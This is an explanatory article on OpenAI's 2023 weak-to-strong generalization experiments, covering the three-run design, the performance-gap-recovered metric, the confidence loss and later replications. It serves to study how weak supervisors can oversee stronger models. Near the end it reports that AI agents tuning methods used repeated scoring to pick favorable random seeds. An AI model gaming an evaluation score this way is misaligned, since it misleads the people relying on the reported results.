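# OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong generalization experiments: setup, results and limits

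## The problem of supervising stronger models, and the experiment built to study it

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI found that a large language model trained on the answers of a much smaller one often ends up more accurate than the small model. They called this weak-to-strong generalization and studied it as a stand-in for the harder problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of the effect on language classification, chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The large models beat their supervisors in almost every case, though by very different margins.

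### Why supervision runs out

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next at each point in an enormous collection of text, which nobody has to label. Doing this teaches it grammar, facts, some programming and more. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it is a poor assistant. The base version of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, wrote fluent text but did not readily follow instructions.

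Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. Suppose a developer has ten thousand film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. The developer runs them through the model in batches, adjusting the model's internal weights slightly after each batch so that its answers move toward the labels. After a few hours, the base model has become a classifier of film reviews. Fine-tuning takes little computation compared with pretraining, and it draws on what the model learned in pretraining.

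Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a model using people's judgments of answers. People compare two or more answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. Finally, the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In 2023, RLHF was the main way to steer chat assistants, including ChatGPT.

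RLHF works very well when the people comparing answers can tell good ones from bad ones. Otherwise, the reward model learns their mistakes, and the assistant then trains on that model's scores. Burns and colleagues give the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run.

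A developer might avoid the difficulty by collecting judgments only on work that people can assess and hoping that the model behaves equally well on the rest. Whether it would depends on how training on one kind of example carries over to another, and in 2023 there was very little evidence on this for models more capable than their supervisors.

### A small model in place of the human

Evidence was scarce because nobody had a broadly superhuman model to experiment on. Some earlier researchers had addressed the problem directly, but only in theory or in toy examples. Others had run experiments in which people supervised the models of the time, which people could still judge fairly well. Burns and colleagues wanted an experiment that kept the central difficulty, a supervisor less capable than the model it supervises, and that they could run repeatedly on models they already had.

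The researchers used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. The small model labeled a set of examples, many of them incorrectly, and the large model trained on those labels. The researchers then checked the large model's answers against the correct ones.

Parts of this setup had precedents. In knowledge distillation, an established technique, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, but the teacher is normally the more capable of the two. Much has also been written about learning from noisy labels, though most of it deals with random errors. A weak model fails on some kinds of question more than others, so its mistakes form a pattern that another model could learn. The closest precedent in AI safety is a proposal called sandwiching, in which novices supervise a model and experts check the results.

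Burns and colleagues also distinguish their question from most work on scalable oversight, which tries to improve the supervisor, for example by having one model write criticisms of another model's output for a human judge. They keep the supervisor weak and study what a strong model learns from the supervisor's poor labels.

The student might learn to copy its supervisor, mistakes included, because training adjusts it toward the supervisor's label whenever its answer differs, whether or not the label is right. Burns and colleagues reason that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels would reproduce its supervisor exactly and perform no better.

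The opposite expectation is that a student could get hard examples right even where its supervisor had labelled similar ones wrongly, because of what the student learned in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should already have some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The labels would then only have to indicate which of the many things the model can already work out is wanted, and labels with a fair number of errors may be good enough for that. Researchers call this elicitation, meaning that training draws out an ability the model already has instead of giving it a new one.

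Researchers at EleutherAI, a group that later repeated the language experiments with openly available models, suggest how both could be true. They compare the training to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on the evidence and on how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. The weak labels are better evidence for the rule "answer as the supervisor would" than for the rule "answer correctly", since the first fits every label and the second does not. But pretraining may have given the student a strong prior toward the correct rule, and when training is short, the prior can outweigh that evidence. The method therefore depends on the student learning its training task imperfectly, because a student that predicted its supervisor's labels perfectly would also reproduce its errors.

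### Three training runs

Each experiment consists of three training runs on a single task, which has a dataset with correct answers and a performance metric.

The first run produces the weak supervisor. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth, meaning the dataset's own labels, which they treat as correct. The small model then generates the weak labels by making predictions on a second set of examples that it did not train on. For the language datasets, the researchers split the training data in half and kept related items, such as two questions about the same passage, in the same half. The separation matters because models do unusually well on examples they have trained on, so the supervisor's labels for those examples would be more accurate than those it could produce for new examples.

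In the language and preference experiments, each weak label was a soft label, a probability such as 0.7 that indicates roughly how confident the supervisor was. In the chess experiments, the label was the supervisor's choice of move.

In the second run, the researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model, called the strong student, on the weak labels, without any ground-truth labels. They then score it against the correct answers on a separate test set.

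In the third run, the researchers start again from the same large pretrained model and fine-tune it on ground truth. Its score, called the strong ceiling, is the upper end of the comparison. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as "everything the strong model knows" about the task. That is a bit generous, since one way of fine-tuning on one dataset may not bring out everything a model knows, but the ceiling is a sensible estimate of what good supervision would have achieved.

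This third run would be impossible if people were supervising a superhuman model whose work they could not judge, because they would have no ground truth for training a ceiling or scoring the student. Burns and colleagues use ground truth to measure their results. They acknowledge that they also checked students against it many times while developing their methods, which risks fitting the methods to those particular tests. To limit that risk, they developed the methods without using GPT-4 (their largest model) or about half of the language datasets.

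### The performance gap recovered

The three scores combine into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) ÷ (strong ceiling − supervisor score)

In an invented example, a weak supervisor scores 60%, a strong student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels (the strong ceiling) scores 90%. The student beats its supervisor by 15 points, out of the 30 it would have gained with correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5, which Burns and colleagues would usually write as 50%. PGR is 0 when the student does only as well as its supervisor, 1 when it does as well as it would have with correct labels, and negative when it does worse than its supervisor.

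Because PGR is a ratio, it can change even when the student's accuracy doesn't. If the large model in the example were replaced with a still larger one whose ceiling is 95%, and the new student also scored 75%, PGR would fall to 15 ÷ 35, or about 0.43. So a PGR that falls as students grow doesn't necessarily mean that the students got worse, because the ceiling may have risen faster than their accuracy.

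A more serious weakness appears when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 76% | 90% | 0.53 |
| 88% | 88% | 90% | 0 |
| 88% | 89% | 90% | 0.50 |
| 88% | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 87% | 88% | 1.50 |

With a gap of 30 points, one extra point of accuracy raises PGR by about 0.03. With a gap of 2 points, it raises PGR by 0.5, so two points are enough to take a student from recovering none of the gap to recovering all of it. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 90% has a standard error of about one point, so much of that change could be due to chance. In the last row, the supervisor scores above the ceiling and the student scores below both. The numerator and denominator of PGR are then both negative, and the student gets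 the highest PGR in the table.

Later researchers encountered all of these problems with real data. EleutherAI tried 25 language datasets and set four aside because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to recover. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid wherever the weak model outscores the strong ceiling, and leaves the entry blank on two of its four benchmarks for one pair of models. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), which applied the design to reasoning problems, the researchers found that differences in PGR between their weak models were not very informative, so they relied on test accuracy instead.

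The ceiling is also not a hard limit, since it is the score of another trained model. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to reward models. Students trained on weak labels with one of its methods scored on average 0.11 points above the strong reference on the kind of data they had trained on, though that margin is tiny and may well be noise. PGR is best read alongside the three accuracies used to calculate it, and with some suspicion where the supervisor was already good.

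### The models

All the language models in the main experiments were base models from what OpenAI calls the GPT-4 family. They share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differ in scale. Burns and colleagues identify each model by the computing power used to pretrain it, as a fraction of GPT-4's. The largest model took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

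Because the student and its supervisor come from the same model family and learned from the same text, differences between them are probably due to scale. But this also makes the small model a somewhat unusual stand-in for a human supervisor, since humans differ from AI models in many ways besides scale.

Burns and colleagues often describe their weakest supervisors as "GPT-2-level", which most naturally means small models of the GPT-4 family with roughly GPT-2's abilities. GPT-2 itself, which OpenAI released in 2019, took no part in the experiments, and neither did GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Some later accounts nonetheless describe GPT-2 itself as supervising GPT-4. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) more accurately described the supervisor as a model on par with GPT-2.

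It is hard to tell how rough the match is, or which of the small models it refers to. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* still didn't define the label "GPT-2-level" when it was republished in conference proceedings (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), and its results don't settle the question. With the best method for the language tasks, the paper reports a PGR of nearly 80% both for GPT-4 under a "GPT-2-level" supervisor and for the largest student under the smallest supervisor, as though these were the same pair. But with plain fine-tuning, which only trains the student to match the weak labels, the figures differ, at about half for the first description and about 25% for the second. It is safest to read "GPT-2-level" as shorthand for a very small supervisor, and to rely on the fractions of computing power where precision matters.

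### What the design was meant to offer

Burns and colleagues claim several advantages for the setup. It works with any pair of a weaker and a stronger model, so researchers can vary the sizes and look for trends without access to the most expensive systems. It needs no human participants, so experiments are fast, and it suits any task that has a dataset and a score. Success would also be of some use long before superhuman AI arrives, because if GPT-4 could learn to behave well from GPT-3-level supervision, developers could align existing models with much less human labour.

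The first of these has held up well. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the same three runs and the same PGR formula, and notes that other researchers had adopted the procedure. EleutherAI's version used a supervisor with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with eight billion, both free to download. EleutherAI's researchers warn that their negative results on ways to improve the students may not carry over to larger models, since in OpenAI's experiments one of those techniques helped mainly when the student was very large. A small pair of models can show that the basic effect exists, but it can't replace GPT-4 for studying every question.

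OpenAI's researchers thought the setup removed one of the main mismatches between earlier research and the problem of humans supervising superhuman AI, but left others in place. They named two: future models may find human errors easier to copy than these students found small models' errors, and the students had probably seen human-level answers to tasks like these during pretraining. Either mismatch could make the results look better than they should.

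### The team and the publication

OpenAI's Superalignment team ran the experiments. The team was named for the problem of aligning AI much more capable than people, that is, getting it to do what people intend. Collin Burns, the paper's first author, previewed the results in a talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a few days before publication. He said OpenAI had formed the team in July 2023 because it thought AI smarter than humans might arrive fairly soon and did not know how to align it. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team together, are among the paper's twelve authors.

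OpenAI released the paper, the team's first, on December 14, 2023. In the accompanying announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI said superintelligence might arrive within ten years. It also published code for the experiments and opened a $10 million grants programme for graduate students, academics and others working on the alignment of superhuman AI. It was particularly interested in follow-up research of this kind. In his talk, Burns had also promised more than $2 million in prizes, but OpenAI moved that money into the grants.

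*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* was an oral presentation at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna in July 2024. The conference version reports the same main results but is more careful on one point. In 2023 the researchers had written that RLHF in its simple form "will likely" scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work, and in 2024 they changed this to "may". OpenAI had already dissolved the team in May 2024, the same week that Sutskever and Leike left the company.

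## Language classification with plain fine-tuning

The language experiments covered more tasks than the chess and preference experiments and gave the best results. Burns and colleagues turned 22 datasets that other researchers had published for testing language models into yes-or-no questions, so the models only had to classify examples, not write text.

The datasets fall roughly into these kinds:

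| Kind of task | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | BoolQ, CosmosQA, DREAM, MultiRC, QuAIL |
| Everyday common sense | HellaSwag, MCTACO, PIQA, Social IQa |
| Science and reasoning from facts | OpenBookQA, QuaRTz, SciQ |
| Moral judgment | ETHICS (four parts: justice, deontology, virtue, utilitarianism) |
| Meaning of words and sentences | ANLI, PAWS, WiC |
| Sentiment | SST-2, Twitter Sentiment |
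| Grammar | CoLA |

SciQ consists of school-level science questions, each with four possible answers. BoolQ pairs a short passage with a yes-or-no question about it. The deontology part of ETHICS describes a situation or request followed by an excuse, and the model judges whether the excuse is valid. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English.

### Turning every task into yes or no

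BoolQ and CoLA already have two possible answers, but many of the other datasets are multiple-choice. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives an example question from SciQ, which asks for the name of the little sacs at the end of the bronchioles (the small airways in the lungs). The right answer is "alveoli", and "respiratory sacs" is wrong. Burns and colleagues paired the question with each candidate answer and labeled each pair 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not.

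A question with four candidate answers produces one correct pair and three incorrect ones, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would score 75%. The researchers therefore kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each question. For the SciQ question, that leaves two items, one with "alveoli" and one with a wrong answer. If one class still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped examples from that class until the two classes were even. They balanced the test sets too, so guessing scores 50% on every language task.

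With only two possible answers, a supervisor that scores 60% is just ten points better than random guessing, and 40% of its labels are wrong. The two-answer format also helps the student in one way, because a student that disagrees with a wrong label is automatically right. On a task with many possible answers, it could reject the supervisor's mistake and make a different one.

### How the students trained

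A language model normally ends in a layer that gives a score to every word or word fragment that could come next. Burns and colleagues replaced this layer with one that has two outputs, one for each class. They initialized the new layer with the weights the model already used for the characters "0" and "1", rather than with random numbers.

They then trained the student to match the supervisor's soft labels by minimizing a quantity called cross-entropy. If q is the supervisor's probability that the answer is "yes" and p is the student's, the loss on one example is

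loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

This is smallest when p equals q, and the push on the student's output is proportional to the difference between them. A label of 0.55 therefore pushes the student toward 0.55. If the student already puts the probability at 0.9, that label pushes it down, even though both models would answer "yes". Plain fine-tuning doesn't reward the student for being more certain than its supervisor.

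The researchers trained all models for two epochs (two passes through the data) in batches of 32 examples. SciQ had about 23,000 items in one of the team's side experiments. Half of those would make roughly 360 batches per pass, so fine-tuning would consist of about 700 small adjustments to the model. The researchers chose their training settings using only eight of the 22 datasets. They also used early stopping, which meant checking the student on a separate validation set during training and keeping the version that did best. The validation set had only weak labels, so they kept the version that agreed most often with the supervisor.

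### The results

The supervisors were pretrained with between about a ten-millionth and a tenth of GPT-4's compute, and the largest student was GPT-4. Burns and colleagues recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. With the largest students, they often recovered more than 50%. These figures come from charts of the median across the 22 datasets, so about half of the datasets had results below the plotted values.

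PGR rose with the size of the supervisor. This is a stronger result than a rise in the student's accuracy, some of which is expected because a better supervisor makes fewer mistakes. A higher PGR means that the student also closes a larger share of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, even though a better supervisor leaves a smaller gap. As a hypothetical example, suppose the ceiling is 90%. With a supervisor at 60% and a PGR of 25%, the student scores 67.5%, which is 22.5 points below the ceiling. With a supervisor at 75% and a PGR of 50%, it scores 82.5%, which is 7.5 points below.

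PGR also rose with the size of the student, which is harder to explain if students mainly copy their supervisors, because a larger model has more capacity to learn its supervisor's mistakes. A larger student also usually has a higher ceiling, which on its own would lower PGR. The student's gain over its supervisor must therefore have grown proportionally faster than the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. This trend is more relevant to people supervising AI, since their abilities stay much the same while the models improve.

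PGR was about 25% at the widest gap, between the smallest supervisor and the largest student, compared with the "about half" that the paper's introduction reports for a GPT-2-level supervisor. Since PGR rose with supervisor size, the simplest explanation is that the GPT-2-level supervisor was somewhat larger than the smallest one.

A rough calculation supports this. EleutherAI assumes that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's parameter count. If so, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2, would take a little over half a millionth of GPT-4's compute, about six times as much as the smallest supervisor. This estimate rests on guesses, and the introduction's "typically" may be looser than a median. The 25% figure is better to quote for the extreme case because it is a median across the datasets for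 two specified models.

### Overfitting to the supervisor

Part of the remaining gap came from training for too long. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples, usually after several passes through them, and does worse on new ones. A student can also overfit to weak labels by learning the kinds of mistake its supervisor makes. Those mistakes carry over to new examples, so this kind of overfitting can begin during the first pass through the data.

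If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and tends to accept wrong answers that repeat words from the question, a student that answered every question correctly would match only 70% of the weak labels. A student that learned to reproduce all the labels, including the errors, would score better on the training objective, even though its real accuracy would be only 70%.

Early in training, fitting the supervisor's labels mostly moves the student toward right answers, because it hasn't yet learned the task and most of the labels are correct. Once it has learned the task, the labels it still fails to match are increasingly the supervisor's mistakes, and further training teaches it to reproduce them.

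Burns and colleagues found that the student's accuracy typically kept rising throughout training when student and supervisor were close in size. When the size gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. They describe these curves in most detail for the preference task, but found the same pattern on the language tasks.

To measure how much performance the students had lost by the end of training, OpenAI's researchers compared three versions of each student: the final version, the one that agreed best with the weak labels on the validation set, and the one that scored best against ground truth at any point during training. On the language tasks, the version that was best against ground truth had a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than the final version and about 10 points higher than the one chosen with weak labels. Stopping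 on weak labels therefore recovered only about a third of the loss. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the version that was best against ground truth beat the one chosen with weak labels by about 15 points.

Weak labels are a poor basis for deciding when to stop training because they contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels. In the imagined case above, a student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would score 100% on the weakly labeled validation set, while one that did the task perfectly would score 70%. Validation scores can show that a student has started memorizing individual examples, but not whether it is learning the task or learning to imitate the supervisor.

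Stopping training at the truly best point is impractical because it requires correct labels, and a developer who had plenty of those could simply train on them. Burns and colleagues call it cheating and use it only to estimate how much a better stopping rule could gain. The estimate is slightly too high, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. For the main language results, they used weak labels to choose the stopping point.

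They also tried standard ways of preventing overfitting. Stronger weight decay and dropout gave no significant improvement, and neither did restricting fine-tuning to small, simple changes in each layer or averaging the model's weights over the course of training. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students worse at reproducing them, especially early in training, but the students were no more accurate in the end.

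The team also tried training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they reached 70% to 80%. The team tested all of these techniques only in preliminary experiments, without careful tuning, so the failures are weak evidence against them. The confidence loss, covered in the next section, did reduce the overfitting.

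Filtering has done a little better in later work. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) tested openly available Qwen models on SciQ, using a two-stage method that includes filtering the weak labels. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, PGR rose from 49.5% to 60.8%. Accuracy rose only from 88.6% to 89.7%, or about one more correct answer per hundred questions.

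Theoretical work has reached similar conclusions about when to stop training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and concludes that the student should avoid training too long on weak labels and that the supervisor needs to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of training with abundant data, that a student can outperform its supervisor if training stops early, while the training loss is still large. At that point the student fits all the correctly labeled training examples. The result is a simple example of the rise OpenAI saw in its curves, but the proof doesn't show how a developer without ground truth would find the stopping point.

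### Large differences between datasets

The medians obscure a lot of variation between datasets. Burns and colleagues also published a chart for each of the 22 datasets, and even the charts' scales differ widely. One runs from 50% to 70%, so even the models trained on ground truth did not get far above chance on that task. Another runs from 84% to 98%, and a third from 80% to 90%. In the third, the worst and best models are about ten points apart, so a one-point change in accuracy changes PGR by at least ten points.

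On some datasets, larger models eventually did worse even when trained on ground truth, a pattern called inverse scaling. PGR is hard to interpret there because the strong ceiling falls as the student grows, so the student may appear to recover more of the gap only because the gap has shrunk. One speculative explanation for inverse scaling is that some labels are mistaken or ambiguous, and a more capable model's predictions would be more likely to differ from them. Checking this would require knowing which datasets were affected.

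The researchers replaced the dataset names in the charts with numbers in a random order, for confidentiality, so readers know which 22 datasets the team used but can't match them to the results. They can't tell, for instance, whether moral judgment generalized better than grammar, or whether the tasks with inverse scaling have anything in common. This matters because the study was meant to learn when a strong model can be trusted to go beyond weak supervision, and ETHICS is the part of the collection closest to what alignment researchers care about.

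According to *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025), the code OpenAI released covers only five datasets: BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA, Amazon Polarity and a set of human preferences from Anthropic. Only the first three are among the 22 in OpenAI's experiments.

Other researchers have since run those three with named results. For *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a team at Alibaba used OpenAI's code and default settings, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student and two different supervisors. One supervisor was GPT-2 itself. These are their results with plain fine-tuning:

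| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Supervisor score | Student score | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 45% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 21% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 21% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 4% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 18% |

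With GPT-2 as the supervisor, all three tasks have a supervisor accuracy between 64% and 68% and a ceiling between 89% and 94%. Yet the student gains 13 points on SciQ and only one on BoolQ. The PGR formula can't explain a difference that large, so it must come from something about the tasks or the supervisor's mistakes.

The better supervisor raised the student's accuracy on all three datasets, by about 10 points on SciQ, but it raised PGR only on BoolQ. OpenAI found that PGR increases with supervisor size for the median of 22 tasks, so individual tasks can differ. PGR on a single task can also fall as the student gets larger. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, PGR on SciQ with plain fine-tuning fell from 56.5% with a 7-billion-parameter student to 49.5% with a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger student was more accurate (88.6% against 87.3%), but its ceiling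 was 3.5 points higher.

Small differences between runs also matter. The 14-billion-parameter student in that paper and the one in the table had the same supervisor model and task, and their settings were based on the same code. Their accuracies still differ by half a point, and their PGRs by about five points.

One proposed reason for the variation is that some supervisors and students make more similar mistakes than others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested this on 15 of OpenAI's 22 tasks with 12 pairs of open models. Before any weak-to-strong training, the researchers measured how far each student's answers overlapped with its supervisor's, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. After training, students improved more on tasks where the overlap was smaller. The correlation was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 when the researchers controlled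 for the accuracy gap between the two models.

So overlap probably explains some of the variation but leaves much of it unexplained. The researchers used the confidence loss instead of plain fine-tuning, and they measured each student's improvement over its own starting accuracy rather than PGR. They also note that they have shown a correlation, not a cause.

The choice of datasets may also have made the method look more effective than it is. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, describes three yes-or-no tests that a model could not solve by recalling its pretraining data: judging chat answers, checking mathematics and checking code. The researchers also removed patterns that would give answers away, such as by balancing correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty in the coding test. They tuned existing methods by hand, including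 plain training on weak labels, and most reached a PGR of only about 20%. That is near the bottom of OpenAI's range for language tasks, even though the two models, with half a billion and four billion parameters, were much closer in size than OpenAI's most extreme pairs.

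## Language classification with the confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning rewards a student only for matching its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss, the auxiliary confidence loss, that rewards the student for keeping its own predictions even when they disagree with the weak labels. In the study's best-known result, this loss let the largest student, supervised by the smallest model, recover nearly 80% of the performance gap on the median language dataset.

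### How the loss works

Plain fine-tuning pulls the student's probability of "yes", p, toward the weak label, q. The confidence loss keeps the same cross-entropy formula but changes the target:

target = (1 − a) × q + a × r

loss = −[target × log p + (1 − target) × log(1 − p)]

Here r is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. When a is 0, this is plain fine-tuning. As a rises, the student trains less on the supervisor's labels and more on its own rounded predictions.

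Suppose the weak supervisor's label is 0.3, closer to "no", and the student's prediction is 0.8, closer to "yes". With a threshold of 0.5, the student's prediction rounds up to 1.

| Weight a | Target | Effect on a student at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain fine-tuning) | 0.3 | Moves down, toward "no" |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | Moves down, but stays on the "yes" side |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | Moves up slightly |

Once a reaches 0.5, a weak label can make the student less sure of an answer but can't directly reverse it. If the supervisor is certain of "no" (q = 0) and the student leans toward "yes", the target is a, which is at least 0.5. The student may still change its answer, because training on one example also shifts its predictions on others.

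This would be risky at the start of training, when the student's predictions are still close to guesses. The researchers therefore raise a steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. On a dataset the size of SciQ, with its roughly 700 adjustments, this warm-up lasts about 140. In the example above, the weak label can still turn the student's "yes" into a "no" until a passes about 0.29, when the target rises above 0.5. That takes about 50 adjustments for the largest students and 80 for the others.

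The threshold for rounding varies by batch instead of staying at 0.5. In each batch of 32 examples, the researchers set it so that the 16 examples to which the student gives the highest probabilities count as "yes" and the other 16 as "no". If most of a batch scored above 0.8, the student's prediction of 0.8 would round to 0, and with a at 0.75 the target would be 0.075.

Without such a rule, a student could satisfy the added term by confidently giving the same answer to everything. But the rule assumes that developers know how common each answer is, which Burns and colleagues did because they had balanced the datasets. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the proportions from the supervisor's predictions, though a supervisor that answers "yes" too often would pass that bias on. They also consider the rule practical only for tasks with few possible answers, which excludes writing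 text.

Even with balanced data, a random batch of 32 contains exactly 16 examples whose correct answer is "yes" only about 14% of the time, so the rule would usually push a few of a perfect student's answers the wrong way. The balancing made little difference for most pairs of models and most datasets, but it helped significantly in a few.

Semi-supervised learning, which trains models on partly labeled data, used losses that favor confident predictions long before the paper did. These losses, including the paper's, reinforce confident mistakes as well as confident right answers. The confidence loss should therefore help only if the student is right in most of its disagreements with the supervisor. On a yes-or-no task, this means the student must already be more accurate than the supervisor, since wherever they agree they are both right or both wrong. Students trained with plain fine-tuning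 usually met this condition.

### From about 25% to nearly 80%

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) across the 22 datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 90%, the student's accuracy would rise from 67.5% to about 84%. On many datasets, students recovered nearly the whole gap even with the smallest supervisors.

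The benefit depended heavily on model size. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. On individual datasets, Burns and colleagues found that it sometimes helped little or did harm when the supervisor and student were close in size, or when larger models did worse even with correct labels. The result for models close in size makes sense if the loss relies on the student being right in most of its disagreements with the supervisor, because a student only slightly better than its supervisor is right in only slightly more than half of them.

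Some of the sharp improvement at the largest sizes may also come from the weight a, which was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Burns and colleagues don't give results that separate the effect of the weight from the effect of size.

The confidence loss also reduced overfitting to the supervisor. When the gap between the models was large, using weak labels instead of ground-truth labels to decide when to stop training lowered PGR by about 15 points without the confidence loss and about 5 points with it. Students trained with it also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but it helped little when the researchers made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into the question.

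Less overfitting during training can't be the whole explanation, though. Stopping plain fine-tuning at the best moment would have added about 15 points, while the confidence loss added about 55 for the most extreme pair. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of models, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the loss produced better students than plain fine-tuning did at any point in training.

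### How OpenAI described the result

OpenAI described this result in several ways. In the paper's abstract, Burns and colleagues wrote that GPT-4, with a GPT-2-level supervisor and the confidence loss, could recover "close to GPT-3.5-level performance on NLP tasks", meaning the 22 language datasets (NLP is natural language processing). The summary at the top of OpenAI's announcement made a broader claim, that a GPT-2-level model could elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities". Later in the announcement, Burns and colleagues wrote more carefully that the student typically performed "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5", and that the method still didn't work on ChatGPT preference data.

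A student that recovers 80% of the gap can be both "close to GPT-3.5" and "between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5". The comparison with GPT-3.5 ranks the student among other models, and if accuracy rises slowly near the top of the scale, the last fifth of the gap could correspond to a full generation of models. The comparison is also loose, because it presumably refers to models from the GPT-4 family with roughly the abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

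The phrase "most of GPT-4's capabilities" is broader than the experiments can support. The students only answered yes-or-no questions. They didn't write code, hold conversations or carry out instructions, and nobody measured how much of those abilities weak labels could bring out. The two-answer format also made the task easier, as did building the correct proportion of "yes" answers into the training loss.

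The result still suggests that, for a typical existing language dataset with two equally common answers, a very weak model's labels can be enough to train a very large model to make the right distinction, provided that training also uses the large model's own predictions. Many questions that matter for safety also have yes-or-no answers. Burns and colleagues hoped eventually to train models to judge whether a statement is true or whether some code is safe to run. In those cases, though, dangerous examples might be rare, and nobody would know in advance how rare. A median over 22 datasets also doesn't guarantee that the method will work on the particular dataset a developer cares about.

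### Settings chosen with correct answers

Burns and colleagues trained the students without correct labels, then compared the students' answers with ground truth to choose a method. But they kept GPT-4 and 14 of the 22 datasets out of this tuning.

The biggest gains appeared on a model that the researchers had sensibly left out of the tuning. They can't simply have fitted their settings to it, which makes the main result more convincing. However, they don't explain how they chose the higher weight for the largest students.

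The larger problem is that the confidence loss can also do harm, even when GPT-4 is kept out of the tuning. A developer with only weak labels would have trouble telling whether the loss had helped or hurt. Comparing the student with the supervisor wouldn't help, because the loss is meant to make them disagree more. EleutherAI's researchers make a similar point about weak-to-strong training in general. They argue that even if a model happens to generalize well, someone has to verify it with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

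A later experiment showed that access to ground truth can greatly improve results. Wen and colleagues had two researchers spend seven days tuning four existing methods on a test of chat preferences, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents, which couldn't see the correct labels but could get a PGR score for as many sets of predictions as they liked. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

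One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, combined the weak labels with the large model's initial predictions, an idea similar to the confidence loss. When the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The agents had also used repeated scoring to pick favorable random seeds, a form of overfitting that unlimited access to ground truth allows.

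### Methods that did not help

The confidence loss was the most successful of more than a dozen ideas that Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried on the language tasks. They also tried standard remedies for overfitting, which mostly failed, and several ways to make better use of what the student model had already learned.

The researchers also tried simpler ways of encouraging confidence. One penalized predictions close to 0.5, and another penalized entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. Both helped in preliminary experiments with linear probes, in which the researchers left the student's weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its internal activity. The team used linear probes to test ideas quickly, and the confidence loss also first showed promise there. But when the researchers fine-tuned whole models, the simpler penalties generally performed worse than the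 confidence loss. They also gave poor results on very unbalanced data, or without the rule that splits each batch in half.

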